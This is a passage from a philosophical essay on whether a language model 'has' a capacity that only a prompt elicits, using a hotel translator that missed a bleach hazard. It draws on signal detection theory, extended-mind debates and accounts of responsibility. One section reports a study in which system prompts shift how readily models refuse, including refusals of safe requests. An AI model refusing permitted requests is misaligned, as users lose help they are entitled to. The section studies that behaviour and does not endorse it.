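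### From the weights to the bare model

"The weights did the recognising" may mean only that the relevant knowledge came from the weights, which is hard to deny when the prompt is one sentence long. It may also mean that the prompt contributed nothing to the recognising, but that doesn't follow. A prompt that stays the same for every manual can still supply a goal or a method for the network to apply.

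A model may also have knowledge in its weights that it can't use without the sentence in the prompt. In Laubrock's experiments, simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity separated human from AI texts well in every model. But the models' own answers were often close to chance, and some models leaned towards answering "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts.

Both of the hotel's runs used the same weights, but they may share only a capacity to recognise danger when told to look. To settle this, we have to say which prompts count when we attribute a capacity to the bare model.

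### Three readings of "has the capacity"

The claim that the bare model has the capacity to recognise danger has at least three readings, depending on which prompts it assumes:

- Some prompt: there is at least one prompt with which the model reliably succeeds.
- Default prompt: the model reliably succeeds with the prompt it gets in ordinary use, which for the hotel is a plain request for a translation.
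- Permitted prompt: the model reliably succeeds with a prompt from a set that the tester has specified in advance.

On the some-prompt reading, the argument succeeds because the safety prompt is a prompt. On the default-prompt reading, it fails because a model that succeeds with the added sentence may fail without it. On the permitted-prompt reading, the result depends on whether safety prompts are permitted.

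The some-prompt reading is close to the simple definition that Harding and Sharadin attribute to most practitioners. A theorem about transformers, the type of network behind most language models, shows that this reading is far too generous.

### One network for every computable function

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that a single transformer of fixed, finite size can compute every computable function if it gets the right prompt. A function is computable if a computer program could work out its value for any input, given enough time and memory. In the theorem, the transformer is fixed before the function is chosen. For every computable function φ, there is then a finite prompt π such that, for every input *x* on which φ is defined, the transformer reads π followed by *x*, writes out some working and produces φ(*x*).

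The proof puts a program in the prompt. Qiu and colleagues define a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Its instructions include moving one cell to the left, writing a 1, and jumping to another instruction if the current cell holds a 0. Every computable function has a program of this kind. Qiu and colleagues write the program in an alphabet of 23 symbols and construct a transformer that carries out one instruction after another. The transformer records each step in its output so it can work out the state of the tapes later.

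The theorem makes several idealising assumptions:

- The network's arithmetic is exact, although Qiu and colleagues also show that the precision it needs grows only slowly with the length of the input and the computation.
- When the network looks back at earlier tokens, it uses only the highest-scoring ones, whereas real transformers blend information from many.
- The network always outputs the top-scoring token, with no random sampling.
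- It can write as much working as it needs and read all of it back.

This transformer is also purpose-built. It has had no training on language and knows no chemistry.

If some computer program could find every dangerous instruction in a cleaning manual, there would be a prompt that makes this transformer find them too. The prompt would be the same for every manual, so it would carry no information about which instructions in a given manual are dangerous, as the argument requires. Yet all the knowledge of chemistry would be in the prompt. It would be as absurd to conclude that the transformer could recognise chlorine hazards all along as to say that a new laptop can already do your taxes because you could install tax software on it.

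The some-prompt reading implies that the transformer has the capacity to recognise every danger that any program could recognise. Every missed danger would then look like a lapse, and no failure could show that the transformer lacked a capacity. Adding Harding and Sharadin's condition that the output must be an attempt at the task doesn't help. With the right program, the transformer's output would change when the chemicals changed and stay the same when only the wording changed, which is enough to pass their test.

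The problem also arises with general-purpose language models. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, found a system prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a system that can carry out any computation. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, did the same for a version of Llama 4, using a system with 1,857 rules. In both cases, the text can grow without limit while the model reads it through a moving window.

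Lewandowski and colleagues even got networks with random, untrained weights to apply every rule. They did this without a system prompt, by training a codebook that turned each symbol into an input the network would handle correctly and turned its outputs back into symbols. They conclude that training makes a model more programmable but doesn't give it its power to compute. They define programmability as "the ease of finding a suitable prompt". They argue that one can in principle attribute any failure to get a behaviour from a model to the prompt.

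If a network of random numbers counts as able to notice the bleach, the hotel learns nothing from hearing that its translator was able to notice it. Programmability is more informative because it comes in degrees. Eight words are enough to get the hotel's model to report the bleach, whereas Qiu and colleagues' transformer would need a program that contained the chemistry.

### Default prompts and permitted prompts

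The default-prompt reading is useful for predicting what the hotel will get, but it is a poor guide to what the weights contain. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested models' knowledge of English in two ways. They asked a model whether "Every child have studied" is a good sentence, and they compared the probability it gave that sentence with the probability it gave "Every child has studied". Models generally did at least as well on the probability comparison as on the question. Hu and Levy conclude that failure on a prompted question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. A translation that doesn't mention danger is even weaker evidence, because nobody asked the model about danger.

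A permitted set of prompts avoids both extremes if there is a good reason for its limits. For the hotel's model, the tester should write the prompts before seeing the manuals and use the same ones throughout. The prompts should also be ones that a person could write without knowing about the hazard or having special knowledge of chemistry. This rules out programs and chemistry lessons. It clearly allows the bare pause and the general reminder from the graded list.

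The tester also has to say how many of the permitted prompts must work. If a model succeeds with one wording out of fifty, it may have been lucky, and the chance of a lucky success grows with every wording tried. Holtzman and Tan distinguish "prompt engineering", which looks for the best prompt for a given model and task, from "prompt science", which varies prompts systematically to test a claim. Only prompt science is much use as evidence of a capacity.

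Searching for a prompt can also put information into it. Lewandowski and colleagues found their prompt for Llama 4 by automated trial and error, using feedback about the rules the model had got wrong. This was legitimate because they only had to show that a suitable prompt existed. But if a tester refined a safety prompt this way on 200 manuals, the final wording might reflect what was dangerous in those manuals even if it named no hazard, so a fair test would need new manuals.

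With these limits, the argument can support the modest conclusion that the bare model had the capacity to recognise the danger when given a general reminder. It leaves open whether the model can notice dangers without a reminder.

### Recognising danger and being ready to flag it

So far, we have assumed that a model with a safety prompt can tell dangerous manuals from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make uncertain judgements, separates this skill from a readiness to flag manuals as dangerous.

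Suppose each manual gives the model some amount of evidence of danger. Dangerous manuals usually give more than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. The model flags a manual when the evidence exceeds a threshold. If a prompt lowers the threshold, the model will flag more dangerous manuals and more harmless ones, without getting any better at telling them apart.

The hit rate is the share of dangerous manuals that the model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless manuals that it flags. The standard measure of discrimination is

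*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A model that flags dangerous and harmless manuals equally often has a *d′* of 0. The position of the threshold, called the criterion, is

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

and a lower *c* means that the model flags more readily.

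The table gives invented results for one model, tested on 100 dangerous and 100 harmless manuals with no safety prompt and with each of two safety prompts.

| Condition | Hits | False alarms | Correct out of 200 | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 30% | 2% | 128 | 1.53 | 1.29 |
| Safety prompt A | 90% | 40% | 150 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Safety prompt B | 90% | 5% | 185 | 2.93 | 0.18 |

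Without a safety prompt, *z*(30%) is −0.52 and *z*(2%) is −2.05, so *d′* is 1.53. Prompt A leaves *d′* unchanged, so it has moved only the threshold and not improved recognition, even though the model catches three times as many dangers and judges more manuals correctly. If one manual in a hundred were dangerous, prompt A would produce about 44 false warnings for every true one, and hotel staff would soon stop reading them.

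Although prompt A is of little practical use, it more clearly supports the claim that the bare model had the capacity all along, because the model could tell the manuals apart just as well without it. But this capacity is modest, and the 90% hit rate exaggerates it. Going by this result, the model missed the bleach because its threshold was high. Laubrock calls this threshold, or criterion, "a property of the model together with the prompt", so whoever wrote the hotel's plain translation request helped to set it.

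Prompt B improves discrimination itself, so success with it shows an assisted ability. If prompt B is in the permitted set, we can still credit the bare model with a capacity to discriminate this well when reminded. We can't say it was already discriminating this well without the prompt.

The same numbers could also arise if the bare model is good at spotting dangers but doesn't always look for them. Suppose that without a safety prompt it looks in only a third of its runs, but does as well in those runs as it does with prompt B. It would then flag 30% of dangerous manuals and just under 2% of harmless ones, which matches the first row of the table. Prompt B would have made the model look every time without improving its ability to tell dangerous manuals from harmless ones. A tester could investigate this by running each manual many times. A model that looks at random should find most dangers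 in about a third of runs, whereas one that discriminates poorly will tend to find the same obvious dangers each time and miss the same subtle ones.

### What the formula assumes

The formula for *d′* assumes that the evidence from dangerous and harmless manuals forms two bell curves of equal width. This assumption fails for a model that looks for danger only some of the time, and it may fail for other models too. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on factual questions and found unequal widths in all of them. The slope, a measure of this inequality that equals 1 when the widths are equal, was between 0.52 and 0.63 for models trained to follow instructions.

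This could reverse the verdict on prompt A. Suppose the hotel's model had a slope of 0.6. If only its threshold moved, until it raised false alarms on 40% of harmless manuals, it would catch about 71% of the dangers, and *d′* would seem to fall to 0.81. A 90% hit rate at that false-alarm rate would therefore be a real improvement in discrimination, which the simple formula would not show.

A tester can check the widths by calculating hits and false alarms at many thresholds. With a safety prompt, the model could rate each manual's danger from 1 to 10. Asking for a rating would spoil the unprompted runs, so for those the tester could use the probability that the model begins a warning. The tester should keep the sampling temperature fixed throughout, because Cacioli found that raising it changed both discrimination and the criterion.

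### The effect of system prompts on refusals

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied signal detection theory to 13 models and 72 system prompts. Some prompts told the model to prioritize answering, others to prioritize refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. The prompts ranged from vague advice to explicit rules with a fallback for doubtful cases. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

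The prompts mainly moved the threshold. The average *c* fell from 0.51 to 0.36 between the vaguest and the most explicit prompts, while *d′* stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. All 13 models refused more readily with prompts about refusing than with prompts about answering. For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, the average shift between those two kinds of prompt would raise hits from about 74% to 82% and false alarms from 4% to 7%. *d′* varied far more between models than between prompts.

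These results look more like prompt A than prompt B, and suggest that a model's ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones depends mostly on its weights. But the main analysis leaves out the runs without a system prompt, so it doesn't measure the effect of a safety prompt compared with no prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth also caution that refusing isn't a direct measure of recognising harm.

The task also differed from the hotel's. The models had to respond to a request that was itself safe or unsafe, whereas the translator has to spot one paragraph in a long document while doing other work. A reminder to look might improve the translator's discrimination much more.

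### Further tests

A safety prompt may help for reasons unrelated to harm. The tester should compare it with a neutral prompt of the same length and form, such as "Check for anything that could confuse a typesetter". If the model also reports the bleach under the neutral prompt, a reason to read closely was enough, which makes a lapse more plausible. If only the safety prompt works, the mention of injury accounts for part of its effect.

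Testing the model on unfamiliar harms would show whether it works out dangers or just remembers well-known warnings. Many safety leaflets warn against mixing bleach and acid, so the model could recognise that danger from memory. The tester could instead invent a polish, state on one page that it gives off toxic fumes when it touches brass, and tell cleaners on another page to use it on the brass taps. If the model recognises the danger of mixing bleach and acid but not the danger of using the polish, its capacity is narrower than "recognising harm" suggests.

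The tester could also name the wrong harm, for example by telling the model to check the manual for electrical faults. If the model reports the bleach anyway, it didn't need to be told what kind of danger to look for. If it reports an electrical fault that isn't there, it is responding to the prompt rather than the manual. And if it correctly finds no electrical faults but doesn't report the bleach, it may be able to search only for what someone tells it to find.

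The position of the safety prompt matters too. Laubrock explains that a language model can use earlier tokens, but not later ones, when it processes each token. A safety prompt before the manual can therefore affect how the network processes every word of it. If the tester instead adds a question after the manual, the network processes the manual exactly as it would have without the question. A model that then finds the bleach had already taken in the information it needed, though it may have made the judgment only when it reached the question.

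Laubrock's results suggest that much can depend on that later stage. In two models, he swapped internal activity between versions from before and after training that had changed their answers about authorship. In the middle layers, swapping the activity for the text had little effect, but swapping the activity for the question and answer cue that followed it transferred much or all of the difference between the versions.

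### A capacity that ordinary use never triggers

Suppose the bare model passes all these tests but never reports a danger unless someone reminds it to look. One could reply that this capacity isn't the one that matters for blame, because it doesn't help the cleaners when nobody gives the reminder.

People are not always excused for never using a capacity they have. Suppose an employee never locks the office at night, but always says, when asked, that someone should lock it. We would still blame her even if the thought never occurs to her at closing time, partly because she knows she forgets and could put a note on the door. A bare model keeps no memory of its earlier failures, so it can't learn to leave itself a note. The reply is therefore more convincing for the model than for the employee.

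This argument is less convincing for a model that writes out its reasoning before it translates, because such a model can check whether the manual is dangerous as part of that reasoning. If it sometimes does so, ordinary use does trigger the capacity, and the problem is that this happens too rarely. The model in the invented example flagged 30% of dangerous manuals without a safety prompt. It could therefore detect some dangers without being asked, but at that rate people should have expected another miss.

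The reply is a weak defense for the people who deploy the model, since they decide what ordinary use is. They would have a good excuse if the model needed a whole program of chemistry in its prompt, but not if it needed only eight ordinary words.

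## Extended minds and extended agents

Suppose the employee who always forgets to lock the office puts a note on the door and then locks up every night. We could say that she is still forgetful but has a useful note, or that she and the note together now do what other people do with memory alone. Some philosophers take the second description literally and hold that such a note can become part of her mind. If they are right, a prompt that helps a model detect a danger could be part of the system that detects it, and not just a condition under which the model works.

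### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) give the best-known argument for this view in *The Extended Mind*. They imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for Inga.

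Their argument relies on what philosophers now call the parity principle. If something in the world does a job that we would call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. Clark and Chalmers illustrate this with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Imagining a shape turned by 90 degrees takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the button that turns it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button just to see whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape for them, we would call that thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently.

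Clark and Chalmers also argue that their view gives simpler explanations. If Otto believed only that the address is in his notebook, as a critic could say, every explanation of what he does would need an extra step about the notebook. They consider that step as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They add a Twin Otto, who is physically just like Otto but whose notebook puts the museum on 51st Street. He walks to 51st Street, so they attribute a different belief to him.

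Four features make Otto's notebook a clear case:

- Constant use: he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- Easy access: he can get the information without difficulty.
- Automatic trust: he accepts what he finds there without question.
- Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, since people may acquire ordinary beliefs without being aware of it. They set no strict threshold, but the fewer of these features an aid has, the less clearly it is part of someone's mind.

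### Four aids to a language model

The theory need not be limited to humans like Otto. In *Extended animal cognition*, Facchin and Leonetti argue that if human minds extend into the world, many animals' minds do too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to AI and compares a harness's stored notes to a notebook. It adds that a capacity the bare model lacks may arise in the whole system.

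Otto's notebook contains facts, but a safety prompt is an instruction, so a closer comparison would be an entry such as "Check the stove before you go out". If that entry is part of Otto's mind, it extends his habits more than his beliefs, and trusting it means following it without deciding each time whether to do so. With that adjustment, the four conditions give different results for different aids.

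| Aid | Constant use | Easy access | Automatic trust | Past endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing system prompt | Yes, it is in every call | Yes | Mostly, though the model may fail to follow it | No, the vendor wrote it |
| Memory file the agent wrote | Only if the scaffold always loads it or the agent regularly opens it | Yes, once it is open | Probably | Yes, in the sense that the agent chose to save it |
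| Search tool | Only when the model decides to search | Usually, but a search may miss the right page | Less, since pages conflict | No |
| Safety prompt added only by a tester | No | Only during the test | Mostly | No |

The standing system prompt meets the criteria well except for past endorsement, because the model never considered and accepted the instruction. Developers train models to follow system prompts, which one could call endorsement in advance, but that endorsement would cover almost anything a vendor might write, unlike Otto's decision to record one particular address.

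The memory file is closest to Otto's notebook, but only if the agent uses it. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) gave agents a very fast store for notes. In one task, agents saved as many as 17 notes but read the store only once per run, getting back at most eight. In the basic version of the store, every fact the agents failed to recall had been saved but was not returned by that reading. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that speed makes a store eligible to be part of an agent's memory, and that the design of the agent's loop determines whether it is.

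In another of their experiments, the scaffold made the agent check the store before every action to see whether it had already taken that action. Each turn had a fixed time budget for using memory. When lookups were almost instant, agents repeated none of 12 actions. When each lookup took about a tenth of a second, which exceeded the budget, they repeated 7.2 on average. A scaffold that compared every page of the hotel's manual with a stored list of hazards would similarly ensure that the list was always used, without relying on the model to remember it.

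Mainen (2026) argues in *The Library Theorem* that a model with an indexed file store is "a different cognitive system" from the model alone, but only when it consults the files. If the model answers without consulting them, as though it already had the answer, it is limited to what its weights contain.

The search tool meets the criteria poorly, for the reasons that led Clark and Chalmers to doubt that the internet is part of most people's minds. The tester's prompt falls furthest short on constant use, because it appears only in a test. In this it resembles a guidebook that Otto consults just once. Clark and Chalmers say we would be much less likely to credit him with a standing belief about what such a guidebook contains.

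### What was missing from the first run

Even if a safety prompt can be part of a mind, it can't be part of a system that runs without it. Clark and Chalmers imagine plugging a memory module into the brain, and say that the processes involving it are then as cognitive as if they had always been there. This doesn't mean that the person could use the module before it was plugged in. The hotel's first run had no safety prompt, so the prompt wasn't part of the system that missed the bleach.

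Someone might reply that Otto still has his beliefs while he is in the shower and his notebook is in another room. Clark and Chalmers do allow for brief disconnections like this, but Otto already owns the notebook and relies on it every day, whereas nobody had written the hotel's safety prompt at the time of the first run. The reply would be better if the vendor always included the prompt and a software fault dropped it from one job. We could then say that the translator normally checks for dangers and failed because it had temporarily lost a part.

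The extended mind view does little to support the claim that the bare model had the capacity all along. The hotel's two runs are like Otto and Twin Otto, who are the same inside but rely on different text. If we treat the text as part of the mind, we should credit the second run's success to a system that includes the safety prompt. The bare model may still have had the capacity, since people can use a notebook for things they also remember.

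### A model that already knew the answer

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, came across a case of this kind when they built Digital Andy, a system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They split 58 of Clark's publications into passages and stored them in a database. When a user asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model.

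With a standard system prompt and no passages, the model answered the question "Who is Otto?" by remarking on the Germanic origins of the name. With the passages, it correctly described Otto from the thought experiment. It also did so without the passages when the system prompt told it to impersonate Andy Clark. The information was evidently already in the weights, and an instruction that contained none of the facts about Otto was enough to elicit it.

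This looks a lot like the hotel's safety prompt, but "Who is Otto?" is ambiguous because there are many Ottos, and the instruction to impersonate Clark shows which one the user means. The instruction may have clarified the question more than it helped the model remember. Smart and colleagues also recorded only one answer to each question in each condition, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

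Smart and colleagues argue that an outside store of information can be part of a system even when the system also holds that information internally. Someone who can do long multiplication in their head may still use pen and paper, and the paper then plays the same role as it does for someone who needs it. The criterion is whether the outside information affects the answer. By the same reasoning, the safety prompt might be part of the system that detected the bleach in the second run, even if the bare model can detect dangers without it.

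They also found a reason to doubt that Digital Andy is an extended model. The app starts each search and calls the model, so one could equally say that the model is part of the app's extended system. Smart, the lead author, concludes that Digital Andy doesn't qualify, though the three authors disagree about how much this matters. The problem doesn't arise for newer models that start their own searches. The hotel's safety prompt is more like Digital Andy's passages, because someone else gives it to the model.

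### Whether an aid is a part or just a tool

Adams and Aizawa argue in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that the extended mind argument rests on a confusion between being connected to something and being part of it. They begin with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerve cells that make a muscle contract are closely connected to the muscle, but they aren't part of it. A notebook could likewise be reliable, trusted and always at hand without being part of anyone's memory.

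Clark answered in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) and again in a 2008 book. In a passage from the book, quoted in Heersmink's *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality* (2016), Clark explains that the connection is meant to make the notebook part of a larger routine that does the thinking, not to make the notebook itself capable of thought. This answers the joke about the pencil, since a single brain cell doesn't think either.

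It doesn't fully answer the example of the nerve and the muscle. We still need a reason to count the notebook as part of the routine rather than as something the routine uses. The parity principle gives one, but only to people who think something is a memory because of the job it does. Khan and Lipizzi concede this about their own fast store, and say that their measurements hold even if the reader rejects the philosophy.

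Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", a property that distinguishes thinking from everything else. They propose that thinking must involve states whose meaning, unlike that of written words, doesn't come from social convention. It is unclear whether a language model has any such states. If it has none, neither the prompt nor the network thinks by this standard, and we can't use the standard to decide whether the prompt is part of what does the noticing. Smart and colleagues suggest that readers who dislike calling a model cognitive can ask about extended computation instead.

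*Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) offers a more modest alternative called embedded cognition. On this view, people depend heavily on things around them when they think, but the thinking happens inside them. Similarly, historians can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy wasn't part of the invasion. Rupert argues that if both views explain the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one that changes less of what we already accept.

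Rupert also gives a counterexample in which Otto can always ring directory enquiries, gets an answer easily and trusts it. The first three conditions seem to imply that he has beliefs about the telephone number of every stranger in the directory, which is absurd. Similarly, a model with a search tool would believe everything on the web. Requiring past endorsement avoids this result, because Otto has never considered most of the numbers. But what counts as his belief then depends on an event inside Otto, which fits better with the view that he is the thinker and the notebook is his tool.

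A defender of Clark can accept that Otto has this special role. Heersmink describes extended cognition as a theory in which a human agent assembles and controls the larger system. That agent can still be only one part of the system, just as a singer who recruits the rest of a band is only one of its members.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes memory files, stored skills and harnesses as ways to move burdens out of the model, and points out that a shopping list does not enlarge anyone's biological memory. Rupert and Clark could both accept this. They would also agree about the hotel's first run, since neither can count a missing sentence as part of the system. They differ only about the second run. On Rupert's view, the network noticed the bleach by using the prompt, while on Clark's, the network and the prompt noticed it together.

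### Input and memory at once

A prompt is harder to classify than a notebook. According to Facchin and Leonetti, Chalmers argued in 2019 that extension is only really interesting when it crosses the boundary formed by perception and action. Otto has to turn the pages and read the entry, so his remembering includes an action and a perception. A model does something similar when it opens a memory file. But the system prompt is there before the model does anything, and it arrives as tokens, just as the manual does, so it looks like something the model perceives.

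The prompt also stays available to the network for every new token it generates. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this window of text the bare model's working memory. Mainen thinks the mechanism is too different from human short-term memory for the comparison to mean much, while Khan and Lipizzi reply that they are comparing only the role it plays. A translator who hears "check for dangers" has to remember the instruction after the sound has gone, but the model can go back to the text, which is therefore both an input and a memory of that input.

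A text doesn't become part of the agent just by staying available, or the hotel's manual would be part of its translator. The system prompt is different because it is the same in every job and governs what the network does with the rest of the text. But these differences are a matter of degree. In Qiu and colleagues' theorem about prompts, the prompt was a whole program and the network just carried it out. It is reasonable to call a vendor's permanent instruction part of the translator and a client's typed request an input because of how people use the product, but the network processes both in the same way.

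### Hanson's extended agents

The anthropologist Hanson (2009) argues in *Beyond the Skin Bag* that when an action requires several participants, human and nonhuman, the agent is all of them together. On this view, when a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue, the agent consists of the student, the database, and the hardware and software that connect them.

This theory is much broader than Clark and Chalmers's because it doesn't require constant use, trust or past endorsement. An aid can be part of the agent even if someone uses it only once. The safety prompt in the hotel's second run could therefore count as part of the agent, even if a tester added it for that run alone.

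Hanson defends the theory with the example of a gun. He calls the slogan "guns don't kill people; people kill people" absurd, because a person with a gun is far more likely to kill than the same person without one. In his view, the person with the gun is a different agent. He is right about the danger, but it can also be explained by saying that the gun gives the same person a new means of killing. If the person fires, drops the gun and runs away, it would be odd to say that one agent fired and another ran. Hanson accepts results like this, and counts a woman on a bicycle, the same woman driving a car and the same woman with the power to launch nuclear weapons as three different agents.

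Another difficulty with the library example is that whether the student needs the catalogue depends on how we describe her action. She needs it to look the book up online, but not to find the book, because she could walk along the shelves. Similarly, no system can flag the bleach in response to a safety prompt without being given one, but the bare model may sometimes flag it unasked. We can't learn from Hanson's theory whether flagging the bleach requires the prompt. We have to test the model without it.

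Hanson's principle also seems to make every cause part of the agent, including the petrol, road, oxygen and gravity that driving a car requires. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended Cognition* (2019) lists a similar objection to extended minds, known as cognitive bloat. Hanson replies in a note that all these causes are strictly speaking components, but that we can disregard any that make little difference or are always present.

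This reply keeps the list short but makes it depend on what we think is worth mentioning. It also treats the constant presence of gravity as a reason to ignore it, whereas Clark and Chalmers treat the fact that Otto always has his notebook as a reason to include it. A system prompt that a vendor adds to every job could therefore be an essential part of the system for Clark and Chalmers but a background condition for Hanson.

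Missed harms fit Hanson's theory badly, because he starts with something that happened and asks what was needed to bring it about, and failing to notice the bleach required nothing. We could instead ask who delivered a Portuguese manual that tells cleaners to make chlorine gas. The participants would include the client's text, the network, the scaffold and the employee who uploaded the file, but not the missing safety prompt. Hanson also makes the separate claim that moral responsibility belongs to the whole extended agent.

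### Degrees of integration

Heersmink takes a position between Hanson's and Rupert's. He holds that some artefacts become part of a person's thinking and others only support it, with no sharp line between them. Where an artefact falls depends on factors such as how much information passes between it and the person, how long the person has used it, how much they trust it, and whether they can use it without thinking about it.

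Heersmink applies this scale to moral reasoning. Someone with a hard decision may list the arguments on each side, reread the list and revise it. Because each step depends on the one before and information goes both ways between the person and the list, the list can become part of the reasoning. So can an ethical matrix, a table in which people record how a new technology would affect each group's wellbeing, autonomy and fair treatment. An engineer who consults a professional code of ethics, written by someone else, only receives information from it, so Heersmink says that the code supports the engineer's reasoning without becoming part of it.

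On this scale, a standing system prompt is most like the code of ethics. It is always present, but the vendor wrote it and the model doesn't revise it. If the prompt tells the model to list every product in the manual and work out what happens when a cleaner combines them, the model's list is more like the ethical matrix. The list could be part of the model's reasoning even if the instruction is only an aid.

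Heersmink's emphasis on who wrote the information is hard to apply to language models. Other people wrote most of the text that shaped the weights, and a company chose the training, yet people don't generally treat the weights as an outside aid. Two-way exchange is probably a better test for models than authorship.

Heersmink also warns against "moral bloat", which would make every technology that influences a moral decision part of a moral agent. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that parents who use an ultrasound scan to decide about a pregnancy share moral agency with the technology. Heersmink replies that the scanner gives the parents information but doesn't take part in their deliberation in the way a list might. Similarly, a second model would be an aid if it reported the chlorine gas to the hotel's translator and the two had no further exchange.

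Heersmink accepts that a person and an artefact can together form an agent, but only if the artefact is closely integrated and the system carries out the intentions of a central controller. Otto and his notebook qualify, but a laboratory with many researchers and instruments may not, because no single person's intentions direct it. The hotel's translating system could be more like the laboratory if the model's developer, the vendor and the hotel each add instructions without knowing what the others have added.

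Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, also separate the two questions. A device may contribute to someone's thinking without being part of the agent. Whether it is part of the agent depends partly on whether the person is in control. Their example is Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD whose anxiety sometimes leads him to bully his teammates. He gets a smartwatch that detects the physical signs of an anxiety attack, buzzes and reminds him to calm down. He learns to recognise the attacks sooner and behaves better.

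The watch does more than a safety prompt, because it detects a coming attack, whereas the prompt is only an instruction to look for one. But both serve as reminders to do something that the wearer or the model may already be able to do. Suppose Ilari leaves the watch at home one day and bullies a teammate. Even if the watch is part of him when he wears it, it played no role in what he did that day. To decide whether he could have stopped himself, we would need to know how well he manages without it.

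## When an aid counts as the agent's own

Suppose Ilari can't control his temper without the watch. If he leaves it at home one day and loses his temper, it might be unfair to blame him for losing his temper but fair to blame him for leaving the watch behind. That depends on whether he could have worn it and knew he needed it, which we can find out without deciding whether the watch is part of his mind.

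### Four aids and who controls them

A short-sighted driver misses a stop sign while her glasses are in her pocket. She is at fault for driving without them, not for failing to read the sign, because she knew she needed them and could have put them on in seconds.

Now suppose nobody ever gave her glasses. Her sight has worsened too slowly for her to notice, and the optician who tested her last month sent the prescription to the wrong address. Her eyes are just as bad and she misses the same sign, but she has done nothing wrong unless the road looked blurred enough to make her wonder about her sight.

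A checklist that she could write herself is harder to judge. Suppose she drives a van and sometimes forgets to strap down the load. She could write "straps" on a card and tape it to the dashboard, which is nearly as easy as putting on glasses. But to think of the card, she has to realise in advance that she will forget. She may have no good reason to write it until a load has shifted.

Finally, suppose the van carries drums of chemicals in unmarked crates, and drivers have to leave when the dispatcher tells them to. Only her employer knows what is in the crates, so only her employer can issue a checklist of drums that mustn't travel together and let drivers wait until they have completed it. If two drums leak and react, she couldn't have known about the danger or written the checklist. At most, we could blame her for not asking for one after an earlier near miss.

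Blame for not using an aid depends on whether the agent could get it, had reason to think it was needed, and could use it with little burden compared with the harm. Otto would be careless to go out without his notebook whether or not it is part of his mind.

### The duty to stay alert

People who forget something usually haven't decided to do without an aid. Murray's *Responsibility and Vigilance* discusses Clarke's example of a man who promises his wife to buy milk on the way home. Joel, as Murray calls him, starts thinking about a paper he is writing, drives past the shop and remembers the milk only when he gets home. Most people think Joel is at fault, although he never knew he was doing anything wrong.

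Murray explains this by a duty to be vigilant. Vigilance is a disposition to become aware of considerations that give us sufficient reason to act. We owe more vigilance on a crowded city street than on an empty highway in Wyoming, and less when staying alert is unusually hard. We would excuse Joel if he had just heard that his father had died, because that news, unlike thinking about a paper, would have overwhelmed his ability to notice other things.

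Other philosophers trace the fault to an earlier choice. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, consider Betty, who fails to mow the lawn by nine o'clock because she is still asleep. She does nothing wrong in her sleep, but she may have set her alarm for 9:30. Murray doubts that tracing always works, since Joel may have made no earlier choice that explains why he forgot. When it does work, the earlier choice may well be about an aid, such as Betty's alarm clock.

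Trying harder isn't always the best way to be vigilant either. Jefferson, Heinrichs and Sifferd (2024) cite Susan Hurley's point that deliberately trying to suppress stereotypes can backfire, while a concrete plan that links a cue to a response tends to work. Someone who knows this and still relies on effort alone is like the van driver who knows she forgets the straps but won't write the card.

The hotel's translator keeps no memory of earlier jobs, so we can't trace its failure to notice the bleach to an earlier choice it made. Murray's duty applies only to agents that have the disposition to be vigilant. To say that the model fell short of that duty, we would need to know how readily it notices dangers while translating.

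### Testing the process that failed

Fischer and Ravizza have an influential account of the control that responsibility requires, which they call guidance control. As Todd and Tognazzini (2008) state it in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, an agent has this control over an action if and only if it "issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". A mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. It is moderately responsive to reasons if it meets two conditions:

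- Receptivity: there is a range of possible situations in which the agent has sufficient reason to act differently and recognises it, and these situations form an understandable pattern.
- Reactivity: in at least one of those situations, the agent acts differently for that reason.

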